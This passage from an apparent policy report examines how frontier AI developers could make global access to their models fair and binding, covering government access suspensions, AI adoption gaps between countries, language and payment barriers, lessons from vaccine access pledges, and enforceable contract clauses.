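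A single country may face more than one of these scenarios at once. Open-weight models are close behind the leading models in general ability, so for teaching or translation the situation resembles Transform or Die. In cybersecurity they lag about twice as far, which is closer to Chokepoint World. A developer that withholds a whole model because of one dangerous ability creates an unnecessary chokepoint for the model's other uses.

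Winter-Levy's most robust advice, to find leverage in the supply chain, suits South Korea or the Netherlands better than Malawi. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose a country's economic and political systems to decisions made elsewhere, but advises against cutting valuable partnerships. Poor countries have the least leverage over Washington, so what the developer does on their behalf matters most to them.

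### What a developer should do

A developer's pledge to benefit everyone does not exempt it from lawful orders. But in most of the cases in the table above, the developer had a choice, and it can decide before the next emergency how it will make such choices.

**A developer should restrict access by user and use before nationality.** Everyone should get the general model, and organisations that need the dangerous ability should apply for it. Applicants in Accra and Ohio should meet the same security requirements. A developer could start with each country's national cyber response team, because one team can protect hundreds of hospitals and banks. The government moved in this direction when Lutnick's second letter approved organisations together with their foreign staff.

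After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality. Such checks would have let Americans keep Fable 5, but they would also have made it easy to cut off only foreigners, and the government would probably have felt less pressure to lift the order. Hundreds of millions of people, most of them poor, have no official identity document and would fail the check. A developer should verify organisations that want dangerous abilities, not ordinary users.

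Whoever restricts access should publish the reason, naming the ability of concern, the test that revealed it and the result that would end the restriction. This doesn't require publishing instructions for an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly suggests that the government could keep its test questions classified while publishing the rule for which models it reviews. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first two, and a published score would have given officials something specific to dispute.

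A restriction should lapse after 60 days unless the developer renews it based on new evidence. When deciding whether to renew it, the developer should compare the withheld ability with those of models people can already download.

A developer should cap the release lag, the time between a model's first availability anywhere and its availability in a given country. The lag can be long even when no government forbids the release. Anthropic opened its Claude chat service to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023, in the European Union in May 2024 and in Brazil that August, more than a year after the first launch.

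Three months is a reasonable maximum delay between a model's first launch and its launch in other countries, since by then a free open-weight model may be about as good. A developer might need that time to meet local legal requirements, but most countries should get the model on the first day. If the developer believes that a danger justifies a longer wait in Kenya, it should ask whether the same danger justifies a delay in California. If it delays the launch everywhere, no country waits longer than another, and the developer has a strong commercial reason to solve the problem quickly. For abilities that go only to vetted defenders, the three-month limit should apply to the first approved organisation in each country that asks.

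When a developer has to limit who can use a model, it should offer a safeguarded version to everyone else at the same time. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June, but with Mythos Preview in April, the public waited about two months for a related model with safeguards. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer should keep selling the previous model everywhere and announce when it expects to finish them.

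**The developer should tell customers what a government order would mean for them.** The contract should assume that an order will come without notice, as it did for Anthropic. It should name the older model that would take over, and the developer should rehearse the switch with hospitals and other essential services. Spreading data centres over several countries protects against an export ban like the one India placed on vaccines, but would not have helped in June, because the letter Anthropic received covered foreigners wherever they were. A clinic that can't tolerate an interruption also needs an open-weight model that it or a local operator can run.

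The June letter left room for individual licences. A developer can prepare applications in advance for health ministries, aid agencies and national cyber teams, and submit them the day an order arrives. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a transparent and fair process set out in law. Developers should press for such a law to include a fast exemption for essential public services abroad, whose users are not represented in American politics.

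## Making sure that people can use what they are offered

Even when a developer offers its service in a country and no government forbids it, many people there may be unable to use it. Medicines face the same problem. Generic makers now sell a version of Gilead's hepatitis C cure for about $60 a course. Yet by the end of 2022, according to the World Health Organization's *Global Hepatitis Report* (2024), doctors had diagnosed only 36% of the people with the infection and treated 20%. The disease causes few symptoms for years, so most people who need the pills don't know it.

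Egypt, which had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C, tested almost 50 million adults between October 2018 and April 2019 to find those who were infected. *Screening and Treatment Program to Eliminate Hepatitis C in Egypt* (2020) reports a cost of about $85 to find each infected person and $45 to treat them. A company that donated the pills would therefore have covered about a third of the total cost.

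Other products are held up even earlier. A company has to register a drug with the national regulator before clinics can buy it, and in a small market, sales may not cover the cost of the fees and paperwork. In 2006 Médecins Sans Frontières complained that Gilead had offered a cheap HIV drug to 97 countries but had registered it in only a handful. Using insulin also requires a refrigerator, syringes and somebody to teach the patient how to measure a dose.

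People need power, a phone, a connection and a way to pay before they can use a chatbot, even though it doesn't have to be shipped or refrigerated. The model also has to understand them, and they need to know what it is useful for.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates, which measure the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during a given period. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). It was 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* gives a share below 10% for some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia.

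OpenAI and Microsoft disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. Microsoft's figures show the gap between North and South growing from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported in August that the gap was closing, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbing fastest in its ranking of messages per person. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that relative growth since July 2023 was fastest in Africa and Asia.

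Both can be right, because OpenAI published growth rates and changes in rank, not levels of use. If one region goes from 1% to 5% while another goes from 20% to 40%, the first has grown much faster, but the gap between them has widened from 19 percentage points to 35. On Microsoft's figures, use rose by about a quarter in both North and South over that year, so the South did not catch up, and the North's rate stayed about 1.8 times the South's.

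Anthropic's figures for Claude are less encouraging. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so 1 means average use. In September 2025, the *Economic Index* gave Singapore 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic (2026) saw no sign in November's data that low-use countries were catching up. In Anthropic's March report, the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use per person, up from 45%.

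Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per person had a 0.7% higher index, so a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much. But Strauss (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that income did not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. This is encouraging, because a developer can do little about national income but a good deal about language or payment.

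| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's diffusion estimates | People who used any generative AI product in the period | How much they used it, and reliable figures for Russia, Iran and parts of China |
| OpenAI's usage data | Adults' activity on individual ChatGPT plans | Company and school accounts, and the level of use in each country |
| Anthropic's usage index | Claude conversations relative to working-age population | Every other company's service |

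Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for access to devices and use on phones, as Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. The estimates are therefore probably least certain where most people own a phone but no computer. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is thin. All three companies also leave out patients whose nurse uses an AI tool, such as patients at the clinics that use dashboards in Burkina Faso.

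The number of users in a country doesn't show how they use AI. OpenAI reports that among the roughly 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries use three times as much of the models' reasoning per person as the lagging ones. Anthropic found that coursework took up the largest share of Claude use in the poorest countries, while personal use was highest in rich ones.

### Power, connections and phones

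In the North, 98.1% of people have electricity and 90.1% use the internet, compared with 88.9% and 65.7% in the South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). If internet use in the South had matched the North's, and the same proportion of its internet users had used AI, its rate of AI use that quarter would have been about 21% instead of 15.4%, closing nearly half of the gap with the North. That estimate is probably too high, since the people still offline are poorer than those already connected. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so part of the link between the two comes from its method.

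Building power lines and mobile masts is a job for governments and development banks, and a developer can at most contribute money. But lack of signal is now the smaller problem. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, reported in *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity* (2025) that 3.1 billion people live within range of mobile broadband but don't use it, about ten times as many as live out of range. In low- and middle-income countries, the cheapest internet phone costs about a sixth of an average month's income, and about half a month's income for the poorest fifth.

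A developer can reduce the cost of data. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines 40,350 questions that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a chatbot over 17 months. Loading an average web search result took 3,107 times as much data as the chatbot's answer, which is only text. The bandwidth alone for a thousand web results cost $2.41, while a thousand AI answers cost 30 cents in total. Other teachers, who did not know the source of each answer, rated the chatbot's answers as more relevant, helpful and correct. An app full of images and animation would lose these savings on data.

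The same study shows the appeal of messaging apps, which people already have and which work on weak connections, but other companies own them. In January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service, though clinics could keep bots that served their own patients. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, which it said more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp. A developer that wants to reach people without good phones should therefore also offer its service by text message and voice call, and pay the phone companies for the traffic.

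Access to phones is also unequal within countries and households. OpenAI estimates from users' first names that women now account for most ChatGPT use worldwide, but that men's majority is largest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. Cheaper subscriptions would do little for a woman who has to borrow her husband's phone. A tool at the clinic or school she already visits might help her more.

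### Ways to pay

Payment is the barrier a developer can most easily remove on its own. Many people who could afford a small fee have no card. According to the World Bank's *Global Findex* (2025), 40% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, which lets them pay by phone without a bank account. Worldwide, 1.3 billion adults had no financial account, but about 900 million of them owned a mobile phone.

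OpenAI accepted payments through India's instant-payment system when it launched its cheap plan there, and a developer could do the same with mobile money in Kenya or Ghana. A labourer with irregular earnings can't commit to a monthly charge, so the developer should also sell access by the day or week, as African phone companies sell data. Small payments cost more to collect, so the developer may prefer to sell bundles through the phone companies.

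### Language

Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than other countries even after adjusting for income and internet access, according to Microsoft. Use seems to rise when models improve in a country's language. In Japan, it rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft attributes to models that had improved greatly in Japanese. On one test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, while GPT-4o scored 80% and 89%. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

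The timing fits, but OpenAI also released a popular image generator in the same period. Japan had the money and internet connections to take advantage, so Malawi may respond less. Models also have an enormous amount of written Japanese to learn from. A developer that waits for general progress to improve its models' Chichewa as much could wait a long time, and will probably have to pay people to write and record material in the language.

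Language also affects the cost of using the API, which charges by the token. A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses the fewest tokens for the languages it saw most in training. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. People whose language takes more tokens also wait longer for responses and can give the model less text at once.

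A developer can fix most of this. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for one sample sentence. GPT-4's tokenizer needed 27 tokens for the English version and 145 for the Gujarati one, so Gujarati cost 5.4 times as much. The new tokenizer needed 24 and 33, a ratio of 1.4. This is weak evidence, because it is only one sentence and OpenAI chose the languages. But any developer could publish such counts for a hundred languages and, until it improves its tokenizer, charge less per token in the languages that need the most tokens.

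### What field studies have found

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an OpenAI model that checked their notes and flagged possible mistakes, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics of Penda Health, a chain in Nairobi. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the tool. The share of patients who said they felt no better did not differ significantly, at 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other.

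OpenAI took part in the study, and the doctors judged written records, which the tool may have improved more than the care itself. The clinics also already had computers, electronic records and a working internet connection. At first, clinicians left the most serious warnings unresolved in more than a third of visits. That share fell to about a fifth after Penda appointed colleagues to promote the tool and gave staff feedback on how they used it. The result would have been much weaker if the clinics had received only the software.

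*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Benin City, Nigeria. Secondary school pupils attended twelve 90-minute English sessions after school, working in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Those offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. In English alone the gain was 0.23. The other pupils got no extra lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from 18 hours of additional teaching.

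Advice without supervision has done less well. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial that tested an AI adviser on WhatsApp with 640 small business owners in Kenya. On average, the adviser made no difference. Businesses that had been doing well did about 15% better, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because their owners asked about harder problems. If the same holds for farmers or patients, a free chatbot could widen the gap between the better-off and the poor within a country.

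The effort that has reached the most farmers used text messages instead of a chatbot. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, based partly on an openly released AI weather model from Google. Farmers didn't need an app, a subscription or English to use the forecasts. There is not yet good evidence of how the messages affected harvests.

### A cheaper model or a better one

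A developer with a fixed budget for a country may have to choose between lowering the price and adapting the model to local languages and conditions. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises poorer countries to adapt affordable "small AI" to local needs. This seems to combine the two options, but somebody still has to pay for the adaptation. *You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026) offers health ministries a more useful measure, the cost per successful task, which developers can also use.

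Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model charges 1 cent to answer a nurse's question in Hausa and gets 40% of answers right, while an adapted model charges 1.5 cents and gets 80% right. Each wrong answer costs 10 cents of staff time to catch and correct. Then:

cost per correct answer = (price + share wrong × cost of an error) / share right

The general model costs 17.5 cents for each correct answer and the adapted one 4.4 cents. If adapting the model cost $300,000, the savings would cover that after about 2.3 million correct answers, which would take 114 working days in 500 clinics that each saw 50 patients a day. Making the general model free would save only 1 cent a question, so it would still cost more per correct answer than the adapted one.

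If the general model is already good, the developer should spend the money on lowering the price instead. If the model got 75% of answers right, each correct one would cost 4.7 cents, and the same $300,000 would take about 17 years to recover. Before choosing, the developer should have local nurses or teachers mark the model's answers to a few hundred real questions in each language, which costs little.

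The calculation holds only if somebody catches the errors. Where nobody can, as when a mother asks about her child's fever at home, a model that is wrong 60% of the time should not be offered at all. The calculation also works against languages with few speakers, because adapting a model costs almost as much for a small population as for a large one. For a language spoken around 20 clinics, recovering the $300,000 would take more than nine years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. Donors, or the fund that collects the proceeds of unused reserved capacity, should pay for such languages, on condition that the recordings and texts become public so that the next model can be trained on them.

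## Making the pledge binding

A condition like that is worth little unless somebody can enforce it, and neither is a reserve of chips, a cap on release lag or a low price for clinics. Each would cost the developer money in some years, and managers will want to drop it then. Vaccine makers made several promises about access in 2020, before they had a vaccine to sell, and by late 2021 those promises had become expensive to keep.

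### AstraZeneca and the end of the pandemic

In 2020 the University of Oxford, which had invented a COVID-19 vaccine, said it wanted to provide its pandemic medicines cheaply or for free. A few weeks later, at the Gates Foundation's urging, it gave AstraZeneca exclusive rights to the vaccine, according to Fortune (2020). The promise that remained was about price. The University of Oxford's *Oxford vaccine reaches one billion doses released* (2021) describes it as a promise to make no profit anywhere during the pandemic, and none "in perpetuity" in low- and middle-income countries.

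AstraZeneca kept the power to decide when the pandemic was over under its no-profit pledge. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca puts a time limit on its COVID-19 'no-profit' pledge* describes a memorandum with a Brazilian manufacturer that let AstraZeneca declare the pandemic over as early as July 2021, or extend the pledge period if it thought the pandemic was continuing. A spokesperson said only that AstraZeneca would seek expert guidance.

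On 12 November 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would start to earn a modest profit on new orders of its COVID-19 vaccine. Meyer (2021), in *AstraZeneca shifts away from nonprofit model for its COVID-19 vaccine*, pointed out that the company had not declared the pandemic over. Its chief executive said the virus was becoming endemic, a permanent background infection, although cases were rising again in Europe. The World Health Organization did not end its emergency until May 2023.

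The group of protected countries also seemed to shrink. Oxford's wording had covered both low- and middle-income countries. Aripaka and Burger (2021) reported in *AstraZeneca starts to make modest profit from COVID-19 vaccine* that low-income countries would keep the no-profit price and that AstraZeneca would take a commercial approach to other new orders. Oxfam Canada's *Oxfam reaction to AstraZeneca's plan to take profits from the COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) counted 75 middle-income countries outside the promise, including Indonesia and South Africa.

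Some poorer countries were paying more than rich ones even before the change. South Africa paid $5.25 a dose in January 2021, while the European Union paid $2.15. A South African official told Dyer (2021), in *Covid-19*, that $5.25 was the set price for upper-middle-income countries, and that richer buyers got a discount because they had helped pay for the research. Health Policy Watch reported that Uganda, a low-income country, agreed to pay $7 a dose for 18 million doses, or $126 million in total. At the European price, those doses would have cost about $39 million. Transparency International's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) reports average prices per contract of $6.26 in high-income countries, $6.72 in lower-middle-income ones and $7.81 in upper-middle-income ones.

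These prices don't prove that AstraZeneca broke its promise. The Serum Institute of India, its licensee, supplied the South African and Ugandan orders, and outsiders could not tell whether the promise bound licensees. MSF said that AstraZeneca could take a 20% profit under its agreements. Campaigners repeatedly asked Oxford and AstraZeneca for the licence but did not get even a redacted copy, according to MSF (2022).

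AstraZeneca's pledge to sell its vaccine at cost during the pandemic was still valuable. By comparison, the European Union paid $14.70 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine and $18 for Moderna's. AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute had supplied more than 1.5 billion doses by the end of September 2021. But only AstraZeneca could define "pandemic" and "cost", so nobody could hold it to either term.

### Moderna's patents

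In October 2020 Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight it. In March 2022 it said instead that it would never enforce the patents against manufacturers that supplied only the 92 poorer countries whose doses COVAX's donors funded, and that it expected everyone else to respect them (Moderna (2022)). Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in several countries.

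In *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc* (2024), the High Court of Justice in London held that Moderna's statement gave consent to Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine only until Moderna withdrew that consent in March 2022. Pfizer and BioNTech had argued that it lasted until the World Health Organization ended the emergency. Mr Justice Richards held that the statement was not a contract, because Moderna had made no offer, and Pfizer and BioNTech had accepted nothing and given nothing in return. They also admitted that they had not relied on the statement when they decided to make their vaccine. Moderna could withdraw its consent without giving them notice.

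The judge relied partly on a standard paragraph at the end of the press release. American listed companies add such paragraphs to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits when forecasts fail, and Moderna's described its statements as "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge decided that a vaccine manufacturer would read this as reserving the right to change course. Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, objected that the text had almost certainly played no part in Moderna's original idea of the pledge, and that the ruling ended the pledge 14 months early. He also argued that Pfizer would have priced its vaccine differently had it expected to pay royalties. An appeal court upheld the patent in August 2025, while an American board struck down two of Moderna's other patents (Goodwin, 2025).

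For the 92 countries, the 2022 version looks better than the original because Moderna promised never to enforce its patents, rather than only during the pandemic. But Moderna attached the same disclaimer to it. The list also leaves out South Africa, so a factory there could use the patents to make vaccine for Kenya but not for South Africans.

The judge noted that a manufacturer that needed certainty could have asked Moderna for a contract that set the end date. A health ministry that plans to rely on a statement on an AI company's website would likewise do well to ask for a contract.

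### Conditions that come with money

Funders can demand such a contract before they pay. The Gates Foundation's *Global Access Statement* requires recipients to share what they learn promptly and widely, and to make the resulting products affordable to the people the foundation intends to help. CEPI, the vaccine-development fund, also includes access obligations in its investment agreements (CEPI, 2023).

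CEPI's strongest tool is a public health licence. In one version, available in the contract database Law Insider, VBI Vaccines gave CEPI an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to the rights needed to make the vaccine. CEPI could use the licence only if certain events occurred, but it could then arrange production without the company's further consent.

Other contracts were weaker. According to Public Citizen's *Letter to CEPI*, Moderna agreed in 2020 to follow CEPI's access policy, but it had to work out an access plan only if the two later reached a fuller funding agreement. Public Citizen also wrote that Moderna appeared to be violating CEPI's principle that vaccines should go where the need is greatest, not to whoever can pay.

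Funders have seldom gone to court over these terms, as far as the public record shows, though neither CEPI nor the Gates Foundation seems to publish a count. Knowledge Ecology International's *Gates Foundation v. Teachscape* describes the clearest case, in which the foundation sued an education company it had hired for a $70 million study of good teaching, under a contract with Global Access terms. The foundation also had access agreements with CureVac, BioNTech and Moderna, and ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation's health strategies* concluded that these agreements appeared to have failed their biggest real-world test.

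Funders have good reasons to hold back from using their contractual rights. They lose most of their leverage once they have paid, and they usually want to work with the same company again. Patients have no such reason to keep quiet, but they did not sign the contract and often can't read it. Even the published version of CureVac's agreement is partly redacted (The Nation's *Is the Shine Starting to Come Off Bill Gates's Halo?*). The *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's COVID-19 Vaccine Development Agreements* (2022) recommended closer auditing, an officer responsible for the access terms and the same dispute clause in every contract. An unused right can still help in negotiations, as Brazil's threat of a compulsory licence did, but only if the company believes the funder might use it.

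Governments are starting to use the same method. Article 9.5 of the Pandemic Agreement would require each country to have a policy on access terms in publicly funded research contracts (DNDi, 2026). In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health began requiring access plans from companies that license its patents, though Think Global Health warns that neither measure will do much without enforcement. The Gates Foundation is paying for part of Horizon 1000, the AI programme for African clinics. If the foundation's usual terms apply, it already has a contractual right to insist that the tools stay affordable after 2028.

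### Who can take an AI developer to court

Frontier developers get most of their money from investors, who have no reason to ask for terms that make the pledge binding. A developer therefore has to bind itself, and the methods for doing so differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Device | Who can go to court | What someone in Malawi can do |
|---|---|---|
| Published charter or principles | Usually nobody, unless the text misled investors or customers | Complain in public |
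| Duties of a public benefit corporation | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Buy shares |
| Control by a nonprofit, as at OpenAI | The nonprofit's directors and the attorneys general | Petition an attorney general |
| Control by a trust, as at Anthropic | The company and large, long-standing stockholders | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | The state's attorney general and OpenAI | Petition the attorney general |
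| Windfall Clause | Whoever signed the contract with the developer | Sue only through a fund or government that signed |
| Supply contract with a ministry or aid agency | The ministry or agency | Press the ministry to sue |

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its purpose against profit, but Delaware law expressly provides that they do not owe this duty to the people who would benefit. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, which at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion means a $10 billion holding. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If Anthropic completes its listing, a charity in Nairobi could therefore gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of its shares. It would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision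 that a reasonable person could approve.

Anthropic's trust can elect directors who care about access, but it gives the public no rights. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust, and that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's nonprofit has broader powers. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group cannot change its mission without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

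The most useful clause for poor countries, which has attracted little attention, requires OpenAI Group to give the nonprofit the models, API access and staff help it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore ask for free API access for public clinics in Malawi, and the company would have a contractual duty to supply a reasonable amount.

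It is unclear whether the nonprofit will ask. OpenAI's critics doubt that it acts independently, since most of its directors may also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, but nobody can order OpenAI to release one in a country it has left out.

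People abroad can at most ask the attorneys general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general over OpenAI's restructuring. The company replied in detail in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accusing them of "serious misconceptions". A Malawian patients' group could send a similar petition, but the attorney general would not have to act on it. American politicians may not see people abroad as beneficiaries at all. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed his state's agreement with OpenAI because it left "a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests" in control (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

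### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract, well before they are enormously profitable, to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The share rises as profits grow relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

Take a schedule like the one they use as an illustration. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. Gross world product is roughly $120 trillion, so the thresholds are $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. A company with an annual profit of $2 trillion would owe:

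1% × ($1,200 billion − $120 billion) + 20% × ($2,000 billion − $1,200 billion) = $10.8 billion + $160 billion = $170.8 billion

That is 8.5% of its profit and about 17 times what Gavi's donors pledged to COVAX by the end of 2021. At a profit of $500 billion the company would owe only $3.8 billion, and Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, would owe nothing. The clause is insurance against one company capturing a large part of the world economy, and it would not pay for any clinic accounts today.

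The company has to sign the contract with an outside party, such as a trust set up to receive the money. People abroad could then rely on the trust if its rules reserve a share for them. The contract also has to cover the whole corporate group, because the company might otherwise try to avoid payment by moving its profits to an affiliate that never signed. No leading developer is known to have signed such a contract.

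### Whether binding promises scare off investors

The closest any developer has come to a binding pledge is OpenAI's old profit cap. From 2019 OpenAI limited investors' returns, at first to 100 times their money, and assigned the rest to its nonprofit. As it needed more capital, investors pressed for ordinary shares, and OpenAI gave up the cap. SoftBank's 2025 commitment of up to $40 billion would have fallen to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This history supports the objection that investors won't fund a company that has promised its gains to others. Moderna made a related argument in 2022, writing that its patents had allowed it to attract investment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who think everyone has a claim to benefit, leave open how to preserve the incentive to innovate.

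But investors object to some promises much more than others. They buy shares in AI companies mainly for the chance of enormous gains, which a cap removes. The Windfall Clause would take 8.5% of a $2 trillion profit and leave the rest. In the earlier two-country example, a 10% reserve of capacity cost about 4% of profit. Investors can factor costs like these into the share price, as they do with taxes. They may worry more about a broad promise, such as OpenAI's hope that everyone can use AI "as much as they need", because nobody knows how a regulator might interpret it, which makes its cost harder to estimate.

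Dropping a promise may not please investors much either. AstraZeneca's shares fell by nearly 4% on the day it announced it was ending its no-profit policy. Disappointing overall profits explain most of the fall, but Meyer quotes an analyst who saw "little enthusiasm" among investors for modest profits on the vaccine.

A rival that signs nothing is a more serious problem, because it can put the money it saves into chips. The developer can reduce this risk by starting with a small obligation that grows as other named companies accept the same terms.

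### A model clause

The following clause would turn the 10% reserve for poorer countries into a contract. The "Committee" is the outside body that divides the reserve. It must be a separate legal entity and sign the contract, or nobody will be able to enforce it.

> In each quarter, the Developer will reserve for Eligible Users at least 10% of the computing power it uses to serve customers, and will charge them no more than its own cost. This duty begins when the Developer first sells access to any model and ends only when the Committee agrees in writing. If a government order forbids part of the supply, the Developer will suspend only that part and apply for a licence within seven days. The parties will count only the hours of computing power that the Developer reserved and announced to recipients at least 90 days ahead. An auditor whom the Committee chooses and the Developer pays will publish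 the figures, by country, within 60 days of the end of each quarter. For every two hours it fails to provide, the Developer will owe three. The Committee will choose whether to take them as computing power in the next two quarters or as money, at the price the Developer charged other customers when it fell short. The Committee or the government of any eligible country may bring a claim before an independent arbitrator. No disclaimer in any other document limits this clause.

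Arbitration suits a contract between an American company and foreign governments because courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States, enforce foreign arbitrators' awards. A Malawian ministry, for example, would not first have to persuade a California judge to hear its case.

The remedy must cost more than the developer gains by breaking the promise. Suppose the developer uses 10 million hours of computing power in a quarter and reserves 700,000 for eligible users instead of a million. If it sells the missing 300,000 hours at $3 each, it earns $900,000. It then owes 450,000 hours, worth $1.35 million at the same price. The Committee must choose whether the developer repays in hours or money, because if the price fell below $2 before repayment, the developer could repay in hours and still profit from breaking the promise.

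## Measuring whether a pledge is kept

An auditor can check one clause of one contract by counting reserved hours. To judge the whole pledge, outsiders also need to know how long each country waits for a model, what people there pay for it and how well it works for them, and they need the same figures for rival developers. The Access to Medicine Index, published by a Dutch nonprofit called the Access to Medicine Foundation, has compared drug companies in a similar way since 2008.

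### How the Access to Medicine Index works

Every two years the Access to Medicine Foundation ranks 20 of the largest research-based drug companies on what they do for people in 113 countries, nearly all low- or middle-income. Its *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* lists 84 diseases, conditions and pathogens, along with 29 indicators in three areas.

| Area | Indicators | Weight | What the foundation looks for |
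|---|---|---|---|
| Governance of access | 6 | 15% | Board members responsible for access, ethical sales practices, published patient numbers |
| Research and development | 6 | 30% | Work on diseases of poor countries, and plans for access before a drug is launched |
| Product delivery | 17 | 55% | Registration, pricing, licences, supply, donations, local manufacturing |

For each indicator, the foundation's researchers give a company between 0 and 5 points. They then weight the points and add them up to an overall score out of 5. A company that averaged 5 on governance, 3 on research and 2 on delivery would get:

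15% × 5 + 30% × 3 + 55% × 2 = 2.75

A company that raised its delivery average from 2 to 3 would add 0.55 to its score. Going from zero to full marks on governance would add 0.75, so a company can still gain a good deal from its committees and policies. In 2024, scores ranged from 1.61 for AbbVie to 3.78 for Novartis.

Some of the data comes from regulators, patent databases and annual reports, but the companies supply much of it themselves. According to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers check company data against public sources and supporting documents, and independent experts review key sections of the report. The 2026 edition covers June 2024 to May 2026.

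The foundation used to give more credit for policies. For 2026 it stopped scoring companies on whether they have an access strategy, because all 20 now do, and on whether they have a policy of planning for access during research, because nearly all do. An indicator introduced in 2024 covers "patient reach", the number of people who receive a company's products. The foundation expects companies to publish how they count patients, set a dated target, and report the numbers every year, broken down by region, type of disease or income group. But the 2026 version no longer requires them to report on patients' health, so a company can score well without showing that its products made patients healthier.

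Patient numbers also mean little unless they are compared with the number of people who need treatment. The three companies that dominate the insulin market have pledged to expand access in poorer countries, but the Access to Medicine Foundation (2024) calculated that their commitments covered only 1% of diabetes cases in the 113 countries. That is roughly 3.5 million people out of 350 million, so a company could truthfully say it was helping millions.

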